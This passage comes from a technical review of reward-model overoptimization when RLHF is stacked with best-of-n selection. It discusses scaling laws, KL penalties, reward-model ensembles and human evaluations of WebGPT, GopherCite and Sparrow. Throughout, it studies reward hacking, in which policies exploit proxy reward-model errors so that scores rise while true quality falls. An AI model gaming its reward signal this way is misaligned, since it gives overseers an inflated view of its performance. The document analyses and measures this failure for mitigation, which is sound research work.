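That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to place a stacked system on one of their curves. Suppose tuning has moved a policy by 40 nats, and best-of-16 adds 1.84 nats for selection and a few more for the cross term. The total hardly changes, but selection may have raised the proxy score as much as a large part of the training run did. A developer who looked only at total divergence would then mistake selection for a minor adjustment.

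When the team plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, RL and best-of-n looked much more alike. This fits the previous section's point that neither an exact tilt nor best-of-n changes the average true reward at a given proxy score. But RL at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-n, and it later reached a higher peak gold score. So the proxy score is the better common scale for the two steps, though knowing it exactly would not determine true reward.

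### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A penalty raised the proxy score that RL could reach at a given divergence, as the theory predicts, but did not measurably raise the gold score at that divergence. The gold score depended only on the divergence, and a larger penalty only made it settle earlier, which they compare to stopping training early.

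The researchers warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows the growth of total divergence even without an explicit penalty. The researchers could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

The human ratings in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, are compatible with the gold-model finding, though they may seem to contradict it. People rated answers from models trained with different KL coefficients. Both 0 and 2 gave poor results, and the best values were about 0.01 and 0.02. These ratings show that the coefficient matters in a fixed training recipe, and the gold-model runs suggest why. If every run lasts equally long, a run without a penalty may go well past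 the peak, while a run with a very large penalty barely leaves the starting point. An intermediate coefficient is then best, even if stopping at the right time could achieve the same result.

Training with a penalty gave a higher proxy score at the same gold score, which matters for a stacked system. If a policy from a penalized run and one from an unpenalized run that stopped early have the same divergence and gold score, the penalized policy has the higher proxy score and so the larger gap between proxy and true reward. When best-of-n selection uses the same reward model, the gold score might therefore peak at a smaller n if sampling starts from the penalized policy. This is a guess, because Gao and colleagues did not sample best-of-n from either kind of policy.

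### Repeated RLHF with fresh reward models

The closest Gao and colleagues come to combining steps is a calculation about repeated RLHF, in which developers collect new comparisons and train a new reward model in each round. Suppose that k rounds cover a total distance $d$ in equal parts, that distances add, and that the fitted coefficients are the same in every round. Each round then raises the gold score by $(d/k)\big(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log(d/k)\big)$, and k such gains add up to

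$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,\big(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d+\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log k\big).$$

Splitting the same distance into k rounds therefore adds $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d\log k$ to the gold score. This assumes that distances add, which is the square-root rule from the section on combined divergences. The team based that assumption on how KL divergence grew in their training runs, and they expect the formula to fail once k is so large that the rounds are very short.

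Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tuned a 410-million-parameter Pythia model over four rounds of RLHF, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and much smaller proxies. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model labeled pairs of answers, and PPO trained a policy against a new proxy with a tiny KL coefficient of 0.0001. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but for most variants the gains diminished after the third. Some overoptimization remained in every variant after the fourth round.

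The diminishing gains are consistent with a term in $\log k$, but the experiment is not a clean test of the formula. The reward models became more accurate over the rounds, so the coefficients did not stay constant. The best results came from training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far, which the formula does not cover.

Wolf and colleagues also varied the starting point of each round. Restarting from the original supervised model was robust but left less room for optimization. Starting from later policies often failed to undo early overoptimization, even though the new reward model was trained on those policies' answers. Best-of-n on top of RLHF also starts from a policy that may already exploit a reward model, usually without a new reward model to correct this.

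### Why the two laws cannot be chained

The best-of-n law describes selection from $\pi_0$, and Gao and colleagues never selected among a tuned policy's answers. Adding the gain from the best-of-n law to the gain from the RLHF law may therefore not predict the true reward of a stacked system.

An example with invented coefficients shows how much can go wrong. Let $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}=0.7$, $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}=0.3$, $\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}=1$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}=0.2$. The gold score then peaks at 1.14 for RL and at 1.25 for best-of-n. Suppose that training has gone past its peak to 36 nats, or $d=6$, where the gold score is down to 0.97. The developer now adds best-of-16, which covers a distance of 1.35 by itself. There are at least three ways to calculate the result:

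| Calculation | Predicted gold score |
|---|---|
| Add the best-of-16 gain from the best-of-n law | 1.96 |
| Add the distances and continue along the RL law | 0.75 |
| Add the distances and continue along the best-of-n law | −3.46 |

The first calculation predicts a large gain from selection, and the second predicts a loss. The third predicts a collapse because it applies the best-of-n law to a distance that best-of-n sampling from $\pi_0$ could reach only with an astronomically large n.

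Adding the gains is wrong regardless of the invented numbers. The best-of-n law rises from $d=0$ with slope $\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}$, so the first calculation predicts that a little selection always helps, however badly training has overoptimized the proxy. But if higher proxy scores mean lower quality among the tuned policy's answers, selecting by proxy score makes the answers worse from n = 2 onward.

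The formula for repeated RLHF does not solve the problem either. Its bonus of $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d\log k$ depends on a new reward model in each round, which lets the gains start afresh. This does not happen when the same proxy guides both steps of the stack. The second calculation in the table is probably closest to that case, but it treats selection as more PPO and uses a law for training without a KL penalty.

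### Ensembles of reward models

Coste and colleagues asked whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. They repeated the earlier setup with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They also ran a version with 25% of the comparisons deliberately mislabeled, because human labelers typically agree with each other only 60 to 75% of the time.

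Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The team combined their scores in three ways. The first took the average. The second took the lowest score, so an answer scored highly only if all five scores were high. The third subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average, which penalized answers whose scores varied more across proxies.

For best-of-n, the lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500, with or without label noise. Using the plain average led to overoptimization on noisy labels, because one proxy that greatly overrates an answer can raise the average. With proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average result for a single proxy by about 30% on clean labels and 75% on noisy ones.

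Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO, where the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it without notably lowering the gold score. A single proxy trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold score. This fits the view that the penalty acts like early stopping, since a penalty large enough to prevent the decline can also halt training before the gold score has risen much. The ensemble changes the reward itself, so the policy can move further before it reaches the reward's errors.

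The results suggest that a developer who combines RLHF with best-of-n should use a cautious ensemble in both steps. In the previous section's three-answer example, the lowest-score rule would remove the exploits if a second reward model scored them as ordinary. But Coste and colleagues tested PPO and best-of-n separately, each from the supervised model, and their five proxies came from one pretrained model and one dataset. If the proxies share any exploits, RLHF would make those exploits more common among the candidates, and the lowest of the five scores would not expose them.

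### Choosing n from measured scores

A developer could also keep a single reward model and look for the n at which true reward peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al.) provides a theorem and an algorithm for this. According to the theorem, as n grows, true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, either rising and then falling or falling and then rising.

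The theorem is stated too generally, for any bounded true reward that depends on the proxy score. Suppose answers are good only if their proxy score lies between the 60th and 80th percentiles or above the 99th. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 33% of the time at n = 3, 17% at n = 14 and 63% at n = 100 (by direct calculation), so true reward changes direction twice as n grows. The theorem's conclusion holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. In practice, it is safer to check a wide range of n than to stop at the first peak.

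Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs one batch of answers with both proxy and true scores, perhaps from a reward model that is too expensive to run for every user. It converts the proxy scores to ranks $u$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\int_0^1 v(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

for n, where $v(u)$ is the true reward at rank $u$. The left side is the rate at which average true reward changes with n, so it is zero at the peak.

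Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and returns the best of that many answers. This multiplies the probability of an answer at rank $u$ by $(\mu u+1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$, which is close to an exponential tilt in $u$. At the same average rank, its KL divergence exceeds the tilt's by at most 0.007 nats. They present it as an approximation to RLHF that needs no training and lets a developer easily change the penalty strength. The approximation is accurate only if the reward is the rank itself, whereas RLHF ordinarily tilts by the raw score.

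The researchers tested these methods on two sets of answers. In the first, a Pythia model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and the researchers deliberately reversed the proxy's ranking of the top-scoring summaries, which made true reward fall at large n. The second test used the dataset from Coste and colleagues, with 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. With several of these proxies, true reward rose and then fell as n increased, without any tampering. A well-chosen n reached the peak, as did soft best-of-n with its randomness tuned in the same way. When the proxy always disagreed with true reward, the best choice was not to select at all.

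In both tests, the answers came from models that had only supervised fine-tuning. Khalaf and colleagues state that the model in the second test had no RLHF or similar tuning. Neither test therefore applied best-of-n on top of RLHF, where the best n may be much smaller, as it was in the three-answer example.

One of their own illustrations shows the same shift when true reward changes smoothly with the proxy score. The proxy score $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1. True reward is proportional to $x^{12}(1-x)$, scaled to a maximum of 1, so it rises until $x\approx0.92$ and then falls to zero at $x=1$. Without tuning, the best n is 12 or 13. The table's other columns extend the example to a stacked system, with an exact tilt by the proxy score before selection.

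| n | No tuning | RLHF at β = 0.25 | RLHF at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

With β = 0.25 the best n falls to 3, and with β = 0.05 any selection lowers the true reward. A developer who calibrated n at 12 on the reference policy and kept it after tuning at β = 0.25 would get a true reward of 0.44, slightly less than with no selection. Tuning at β = 0.25 moves the policy only 0.48 nats from the reference, so the developer would see little sign of the problem on a training chart. The peak true reward is nearly the same in the first two columns, as the one-step hypothesis predicts. HedgeTune would still work after tuning, provided that the calibration answers came from the tuned policy.

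### A rise and fall on math problems

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used no gold model because its tasks have right answers. The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Meta's instruct models normally go through preference tuning after supervised fine-tuning, so the study very likely tested a stacked system, though it does not treat it as one. As with the Llama model in the first section, the reward model that chose among the answers was not the one that guided tuning.

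On GSM8K, the school math problems where Huang and colleagues saw a similar decline, accuracy with the open reward model OASST peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, a harder set, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A separate reward model therefore does not prevent overoptimization, at least when it is poorly suited to the problems it judges.

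The proposed remedy, which the researchers call caution, lowers the score of unusual answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers sampled from the generator. The network's error is small for answers like those in its training set and large for unfamiliar ones. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward score and return the answer with the highest result. On GSM8K, this raised peak accuracy to 82.6%, and accuracy at n = 512 was 81.1%. On the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked better than combining familiarity with the reward score.

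Some of this gain comes from better formatting. The prompt required the model to put its final number after a fixed marker, but the reward model often gave higher scores to long explanations that left the marker out. In one example, the answer it ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong, verbose and badly formatted. With caution, that answer ranked 996th. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but some ignore the format, and that favoring familiar answers at least removes the badly formatted ones. The fall in accuracy may therefore partly reflect correct answers in the wrong format, which is a real failure for a user who needs that format, but a milder one than bad arithmetic.

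In a stacked system, the familiar answers are those of the tuned policy. If RLHF has made an exploit common, the network will learn to reproduce it, and caution will barely penalize it. Training the network on answers from $\pi_0$ instead would penalize exploits that tuning had made common, but also improvements that $\pi_0$ rarely produced. The experiments use a single generator, so they do not compare the two choices.

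### The missing experiment

The four main studies of selection differ in where their candidates came from:

| Study | Source of candidates | Preference-tuned before selection? | Most candidates per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3 models after supervised fine-tuning | No | 60,000 |
| Coste and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B after supervised fine-tuning | No | 12,500 |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Pythia models after supervised fine-tuning | No | 60,000 |
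| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Very likely | 512 |

The best-controlled evidence thus concerns selection from untuned models, and the one study that probably applies best-of-n to a tuned model does not vary the tuning. None of these main studies of overoptimization tunes the same model at several KL coefficients and plots true reward against n for each, though such a plot may exist elsewhere. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which compares a new training algorithm with PPO, does part of this experiment. It varies the KL coefficient and plots reward-model score against divergence from the supervised model on a summarization and a dialogue dataset, but it reports no gold scores or best-of-n selection in that comparison.

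The full experiment would need little that is new. A team would start with one supervised model, one gold reward model and one proxy, and tune the supervised model at perhaps five values of β, with several random seeds. They would save checkpoints during each run to compare stopping early under a small penalty with training longer under a large one. They would then draw N answers per prompt from each tuned policy and score them with both reward models.

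One batch of N answers is enough for every n up to N. If $v_{(i)}$ is the gold score of the answer with the i-th lowest proxy score, the average gold score of best-of-n is

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,v_{(i)},$$

because the fraction is the probability that answer i is the highest-scoring one in a random choice of n. This is the kind of estimate that Gao and colleagues used for intermediate values of n. The cost is moderate at the scale of these studies. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor to generate and score 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. At the same rate, 1,000 answers per prompt would take about 56 hours for each tuned policy.

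The comparison also needs baselines that use only one of the two steps: best-of-n from $\pi_0$ with a much larger n, and RLHF without selection at smaller values of β. Since RL and best-of-n use KL divergence so differently, the team should compare systems both at equal total divergence and at equal proxy score. They would estimate total divergence from the log-probabilities of the winning answers. They should also record answer length, because *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* found large differences in length that did not show up in the estimated KL.

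The three hypotheses predict different results. If the stack acts as one stronger step, plots of gold score against proxy score should nearly coincide for all values of β, and tuning should only reduce the n at which the peak occurs. If losses add, the gap between the proxy and gold score gains should equal the sum of the gaps for RLHF alone and for best-of-n from $\pi_0$. A gap consistently larger or smaller than that sum, together with curves that do not coincide, would be evidence of an interaction. Repeating the selection step with a second proxy, trained on separate comparisons, would show how much of any extra loss comes from using the same reward model twice.

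A version of this experiment needs no training. The public dataset with 12,600 answers per prompt includes gold scores, and a proxy reward model can score the same answers. For each prompt, a researcher would give every answer a weight proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, scale the weights to sum to one, and sort the answers by proxy score. If $W_i$ is the total weight of the $i$ lowest-scoring answers, best-of-n from the tilted policy returns answer $i$ with probability $W_i^n-W_{i-1}^n$. Averaging the gold scores with these probabilities gives the true reward of the stacked policy for any $\beta$ and $n$.

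This calculation assumes that RLHF reaches the exact tilt, so it would isolate the effect of the reward model's errors. With 12,600 equally likely answers, the total divergence cannot exceed $\log 12{,}600\approx9.4$ nats, and the results would become noisy well before that. The calculation would also miss any exploit that PPO would discover and make common but that the supervised model never produced in 12,600 attempts. A gap between the reweighted curves and those from tuned models would therefore measure how much actual training changes the outcome of later selection.

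## Human evaluations of systems that used both steps

In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind built three question-answering systems that combined RL with best-of-n sampling, and asked people to rate the answers. In each system, best-of-n sampling appears to have improved the RL-tuned model's answers. It is less clear that RL added much to best-of-n sampling alone. The models were far weaker than current ones, and no team selected among more than 64 answers, so the ratings provide little evidence about selection at large n.

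### WebGPT

*WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, describes a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in 2021 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. The model issues commands to search, follow links and quote passages, then writes an answer that cites its quotes. Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

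The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 recordings of people doing the task. This supervised model is the reference policy. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons. They used the reward model for PPO, with a KL penalty toward the supervised model, and for best-of-n sampling from either the supervised or the RL model.

The researchers tested three model sizes and gave the larger models more samples, a pairing that came from their analysis of how to spend a fixed amount of computing power:

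| Model size (parameters) | Divergence of RL model from supervised model (nats) | n | Formula for best-of-n (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 10.5 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 13 billion | 6.8 | 16 | 1.84 |
| 175 billion | about 12 | 64 | 3.17 |

The divergences for RL cover a whole episode, including the browsing commands.

At the largest size, labelers preferred the RL model's answers to the supervised model's 58% of the time. They preferred best-of-64 answers from the supervised model to single answers from it 68% of the time. Best-of-64 therefore improved on the supervised model more than RL did, with about a quarter of the KL divergence. This fits the later finding by Gao and colleagues that RL uses KL divergence much less efficiently than best-of-n.

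The team tested the combination by comparing best-of-n from the RL model with best-of-n from the supervised model at the same n. Evaluators slightly preferred the RL model's answers when neither model used best-of-n selection, but RL gave no improvement when both did, so the team left it out of the final system. That system used best-of-64 from the supervised model, and evaluators preferred its answers 56% of the time over those of the people who had recorded the demonstrations.

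The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough estimate of how far the gains fell short of adding. In this model, a 58% preference corresponds to a quality difference of 0.32 points and a 68% preference to 0.75 points. If the gains added, the stacked model would lead the supervised model by 1.08 points and win 75% of the time. The RL model would also keep its 58% advantage when both models used best-of-64. Since that advantage disappeared, selection must have improved the RL model by only about 0.43 points, 43% less than it improved the supervised model.

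Even so, a difference of 0.43 points means that labelers would prefer the RL model's best-of-64 answer to a single answer from it about 61% of the time. A developer who already had the RL model would still have good reason to add selection. The 61% estimate is crude, because it treats preferences averaged over many questions as if they came from one question.

### Why RL added so little

Nakano and colleagues suggest two reasons. Both steps optimize the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize, especially with RL. RL also reduces the policy's entropy, so the n answers differ less and best-of-n selection has less effect.

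Either a narrower spread of scores or greater reward model error could account for the whole loss. In the normal model from the theory section, RL leaves the spread of scores unchanged, and selection adds as much true reward after RL as before. If RL cut the spread by 43%, selection would lose 43% of its benefit even with a perfect reward model. The same loss could occur with an unchanged spread if a larger share of each gain in score came from the reward model's errors.

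These two accounts predict different reward-model scores. If the answers had become too similar, selection would raise the score less after RL than before. If the reward model's errors were the cause, selection would raise the score as much as before, but people would not see a matching improvement. The team's comparison of the two models under selection reports human preferences but not reward-model scores, so it doesn't show which account is correct.

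Some evidence points toward reward-model errors. The team trained a second, "validation" reward model on separate comparisons and found that it predicted human preferences well for best-of-n up to n = 64. But they recommend using it only to evaluate systems that had not used RL against a reward model. This suggests that RL had raised the score partly by exploiting errors that the validation model shared, despite its separate training data. The original reward model was also trained mainly on answers from the supervised model and from best-of-n, which may have made it less reliable on the RL model's answers.

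Another possible explanation, which requires neither effect, is that RL and selection fix the same faults. Suppose that 30% of the supervised model's answers contain a serious mistake, that RL halves this to 15%, and that the reward model always scores answers with a mistake below answers without one. With a single answer, RL removes 15 mistakes per 100 questions. With best-of-4, the selected answer contains a mistake only if all four answers do, which happens 0.8% of the time for the supervised model and 0.05% for the RL model. RL's advantage shrinks to less than one mistake per 100 questions.

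Several features of the design make it hard to tell these explanations apart:

- Model size and n rise together, so a difference between the three comparisons could come from either.
- There is one RL model at each size, so the comparison does not show whether a larger or smaller KL divergence would have worked better with selection.
- The team chose when to stop RL without selection in mind. For the 175-billion-parameter model it compared a couple of KL budgets using human evaluations, and it based the choices for the smaller models on those results.
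- Because of a bug, RL at the two smaller sizes used the reward model's latest weights, while best-of-n used a running average of its weights over training. The two versions came from the same training run and probably shared most of their errors, so this was not a real test of separate reward models.

The team could have tested this by using the validation reward model to select among both models' answers. If RL had then regained its advantage, the shared reward model would have been the likely cause. If RL had still added nothing, low entropy or overlapping improvements would have been more likely causes.

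### GopherCite

DeepMind's GopherCite answers questions and supports each answer with an exact quote from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) write that their results agree with WebGPT's on how RL compares with supervised fine-tuning when both are used with best-of-n selection. Their figures support this for only one of their two datasets.

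The system starts from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. The team fine-tuned it on answers that human raters had approved, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 33,000 comparisons, and then applied advantage actor-critic, an RL algorithm. The RL loss weighted the KL penalty at 0.1 and the reward at 0.9. For selection, the system sent the question to Google Search and sampled answers based on different search results in turn. RL and selection used the same reward model, but RL also subtracted a penalty for malformed quotes.

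Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote supported it. The evaluation covered 115 questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of mostly short factual questions, and 121 from ELI5. The table shows how often the answers were both plausible and supported:

| Questions | Answer returned | Supervised model | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | First sample | 50.4% | 60.9% |
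| NaturalQuestions | Best of 64 | 80.0% | 74.8% |
| ELI5 | First sample | 36.4% | 46.3% |
| ELI5 | Best of 64 (supervised) or 16 (RL) | 57.9% | 66.9% |

Without selection, the RL model gave good answers to 12 more questions than the supervised model in each dataset. With selection, it did worse than the supervised model on NaturalQuestions and better on ELI5. The supervised model had more samples to select from in that ELI5 comparison, which favors it if more samples help. Menick and colleagues also report that the RL model beat the supervised model on ELI5 at every number of samples they tried.

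On ELI5, the gains from RL and selection nearly added up. RL alone raised the share of good answers by 9.9 percentage points and selection alone by 21.5, so the sum of the two gains would have brought the share to 67.8%. The system that used both steps reached 66.9% with only 16 samples. A shared reward model and a loss of variety therefore do not always cancel the benefit of using both steps.

On NaturalQuestions, adding the separate gains from RL and selection would give 90.5%, but the system that used both scored 74.8%. There was little room for improvement, since raters found the dataset's human-written answers and evidence good only 83.5% of the time and selection from the supervised model had already reached 80%. That would explain why adding RL did not help, but not why it seemed to lower the score.

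It may not have hurt. The gap between 80.0% and 74.8% is six questions out of 115, or about one standard error if we treat the two sets of ratings as independent. The opposite gap on ELI5 is 11 questions out of 121, or about 1.5 standard errors, so neither result is strong evidence by itself.

Menick and colleagues offer two explanations for the result on NaturalQuestions. The first, which Nakano and colleagues also gave, is that RL made the answers less varied. This could matter more for short factual answers, which repeat more often. The second is that the team used four times as many ELI5 questions as NaturalQuestions questions in RL training, to improve longer answers. This would explain why results differ between the two datasets, but it concerns the mix of training questions rather than how RL and selection combine.

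A second measure shows much smaller differences. Raters also compared the answers with human-written ones:

| Comparison | Supervised model, best of 64 | RL model, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the human-written answer, NaturalQuestions | 49.5% | 44.1% |
| Preferred to the top Reddit answer, ELI5 | 41.7% | 42.9% |

The 90% confidence intervals extend more than seven points in each direction, so neither difference is clear. On ELI5, the large advantage in plausible and supported answers almost disappears. The two comparisons use different numbers of samples for the RL model. The second also depended partly on style, since raters often based their choice on an answer's structure and the model's answers tended to be shorter than those on Reddit.

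The one hint of overoptimization is that, on ELI5, the share of plausible answers from the RL model fell as the number of samples grew. The team reports the RL model's results at 16 samples, the number that worked best in its tests, and the supervised model's results at 64. The theory predicts a smaller best n after RL tuning, but with only 121 questions the pattern could be due to chance.

### Sparrow

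Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot based on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, gives more favorable evidence for combining the steps. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained two reward models for it. The preference model predicts which reply people will choose. The rule model estimates the probability that Sparrow has broken a given rule, such as a ban on threats or on financial advice.

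These models are separate in what they measure, but both steps use both of them. Sparrow is therefore not an example of tuning with one reward model and selecting with another. The two steps do combine the scores differently. RL adds the preference score to the average rule score, after putting both on a common scale, and includes small rewards for valid and concise replies. Selection uses

$$\sigma\big(r_{\text{pref}}-\bar r_{\text{pref}}\big)\left(\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i\right)^{1/k},$$

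where $\bar r_{\text{pref}}$ is the average preference score on a validation set and $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$.

Multiplying the probabilities makes selection more sensitive to a single serious violation. If a reply clearly follows 22 of 23 rules but has only a 1% chance of following the last, the product term falls by 18%, while a plain average falls by 4%. These percentages are not directly comparable as penalties because of the normalization in RL, but they show that RL and selection can rank the same replies differently. This should make the cross term smaller than if the two scores were identical.

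With best-of-8, Sparrow writes four replies without searching and four that use search results. The reward models then choose one of the eight. Selection therefore also determines whether the user sees a reply with evidence from the web, which itself affects quality.

Glaese and colleagues measured how often raters preferred a system's reply and how often participants could make the system break a particular rule. In the preference test, raters chose among the system's reply and replies from two versions of Chinchilla that were prompted but not trained further, one that always searched and one that never did. RL with best-of-8 performed best on both measures, and participants got it to break the rule 8% of the time.

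Selection raised the preference rate for the prompted, supervised and RL models. Supervised fine-tuning and RL both made the model more resistant to attempts to make it break the rules. The researchers conclude that RL and selection complement each other.

Raters also judged how often the evidence supported a plausible reply, on turns that called for facts and where the system showed evidence:

| Model | With little or no selection | Best of 8 |
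|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 70% | 71% |
| Supervised | 57% | 76% |
| RL | 68% (best of 2) | 78% |

Selection improved the RL model by 10 points, but under best-of-8 the RL model was only two points better than the supervised one. The two-point difference has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so on this measure RL added no clear benefit to selection, much as in WebGPT. Sparrow's preference and violation rates are stronger evidence for RL.

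The middle column of the table also shows why the effect of selection is hard to isolate. The prompted and supervised models decided whether to search by comparing the probabilities of starting a search query and starting a reply. The RL model had no version that decided this way. Its baseline wrote one reply with evidence and one without, and the reward models chose between them. The supervised model's 19-point gain from best-of-8 therefore combines better choices among replies with better decisions about when to show evidence. The RL model's comparison is between best-of-2 and best-of-8, so it leaves out any effect of choosing between the first two replies.

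Glaese and colleagues also ran tests without search or selection. Training on the preference model alone made replies much more popular but increased rule violations. Adding the rule model to the reward reduced violations, as did including conversations in which prompts from people or models were meant to provoke them. The preference model evidently rewarded some replies that broke the rules, and the rule model corrected part of this error.

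But a second reward model helps only where it is accurate. Sparrow became no more resistant to breaking its rules on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. The team had collected less data for these rules, partly to protect its raters from distressing material. Many of the raters who supplied preferences had also never worked on the rules, so they may have chosen replies that broke them. When both steps rely on the same two models, selection is unlikely to correct RL's mistakes in these areas.

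### Selection used to make training data

Some developers use best-of-n only during training. They sample several answers to each prompt and fine-tune the model on the best one. Users then see a single answer from the fine-tuned model. This is not a stacked policy as defined here, although many papers call both uses "rejection sampling".

In the early rounds of RLHF for its Llama 2 chat models (2023), Meta fine-tuned the model on the answers that its reward models scored highest. In later rounds it added PPO, starting from the model produced by the earlier rounds. This reverses the order in WebGPT, where selection came after PPO.

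Selection during training changes the model's weights, so a developer can use the model's log-probabilities to measure the resulting divergence in the usual way. If fine-tuning reproduced best-of-n perfectly, further selection at deployment with the same scores would follow the earlier rule for repeated best-of-n.

Meta's team also measured how the highest reward among N samples changes with the sampling temperature. The best temperature changed over the course of RLHF, and for a model tuned with RLHF it was between 1.2 and 1.3 with 10 to 100 samples. A temperature above 1 spreads probability more evenly, so this is consistent with RLHF making samples too similar for selection to work well at a temperature of 1. But these curves show reward-model scores, not human ratings, and a higher temperature could also produce more answers that the reward model overrates.

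For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues used human evaluations to choose a temperature of 0.8 for their final systems, none of which included RL. If an RL model needs a higher temperature, comparing it with a supervised model at the temperature that suits the supervised model would understate how well RL combined with best-of-n sampling can perform.

Human raters can also select the answers. For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues had the original Gopher model write tens of thousands of answers and fine-tuned it on those that raters judged plausible and supported. Because people chose these answers, a reward model's mistakes could not affect this selection, but raters could still favor answers that only looked convincing.

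### Comparing the systems

The systems differ in task, number of samples and reward models, but none of these differences neatly separates the cases where RL helped from those where it did not:

| System | Task | n | Reward models | Effect of RL when selection is already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Explanations (ELI5) | 4, 16 or 64 | One, used in both steps | No clear gain |
| GopherCite | Short factual answers | 64 | One, used in both steps | 5 points fewer good answers, within the noise |
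| GopherCite | Explanations (ELI5) | 16 with RL, 64 without | One, used in both steps | 9 points more good answers, uncertain |
| Sparrow | Conversations | 8 | Two, both used in both steps | Best preference and violation rates, but little change in supported answers |

Each system used the same reward model or models for both tuning and selection, so the ratings do not test whether the combination would work better with separate reward models, as the theory suggests it would when their errors differ. The task does not determine the outcome, since WebGPT and GopherCite got different results on ELI5 questions. RL added nothing in WebGPT's smallest model, which used an n of 4, so a small n is not enough to explain RL's success in Sparrow.

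The size of the reward model does not explain the pattern either. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models can withstand more optimization. WebGPT's largest model used a 175-billion-parameter reward model, the same size as itself, while GopherCite's reward model had only 7 billion parameters. Yet it was GopherCite that seemed to gain from both steps on ELI5.

Part of the disagreement may be noise. When Glaese and colleagues retested GopherCite with RL and 16 samples, using the original rating procedure on 121 questions from the same ELI5 set, raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, compared with 67% in the original evaluation. This eight-point difference between two evaluations of the same system is almost as large as the difference RL appeared to make.

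All three systems also searched the web, so their candidates could differ in both sources and wording. GopherCite based its samples on different search results, and a WebGPT model could visit different pages in each attempt. Nakano and colleagues list this as one reason selection did so well, because the reward model can score what each attempt found once it is finished. RL may make a model's wording more uniform without making the web pages it reads more alike. Selection could therefore help a tuned model less when it answers from memory, because all the variety then has to come from the model itself.

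## Loss of variety after tuning, and training that anticipates selection

Best-of-n sampling can only choose among the answers a model produces, so if tuning makes those answers more alike, the best of 16 may be hardly better than the first. Measurements on open models show large losses of variety after tuning, although much of the loss occurs before any reinforcement learning. Some teams have responded by training models to do well under best-of-n sampling. This can improve the selected answers, but there is little evidence that it reduces overoptimization.

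### What a narrower spread costs

When tuning narrows the standard deviation of normally distributed scores from 1 to 0.5, the gain from best-of-16 falls from 1.77 to 0.88, and a developer would need nearly 3,000 samples per prompt to recover the original gain. The divergence that selection adds stays at 1.84 nats as long as answers rarely repeat, so the reward gained per nat of that divergence also falls by half.

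Exact RLHF leaves the spread of normally distributed rewards unchanged, but it can narrow other distributions. In the earlier example where scores cluster just below a maximum, tuning at β = 0.5 cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 1/3, and the gain from best-of-16 falls from 0.94 to 0.31. This loss is harmless because selection adds less only when the answers are already close to the best possible score.

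The loss of variety is worse if tuning makes answers more alike in quality but not in the reward model's errors. In the earlier normal model, true reward and error have equal variance. If tuning halves the standard deviation of true reward but leaves the error's unchanged, best-of-16 raises the proxy score by 1.40 instead of 1.77, a loss of 21%. The gain in true reward falls from 0.88 to 0.28, a loss of 68%, and a developer who watched only the reward model's scores would miss most of it.

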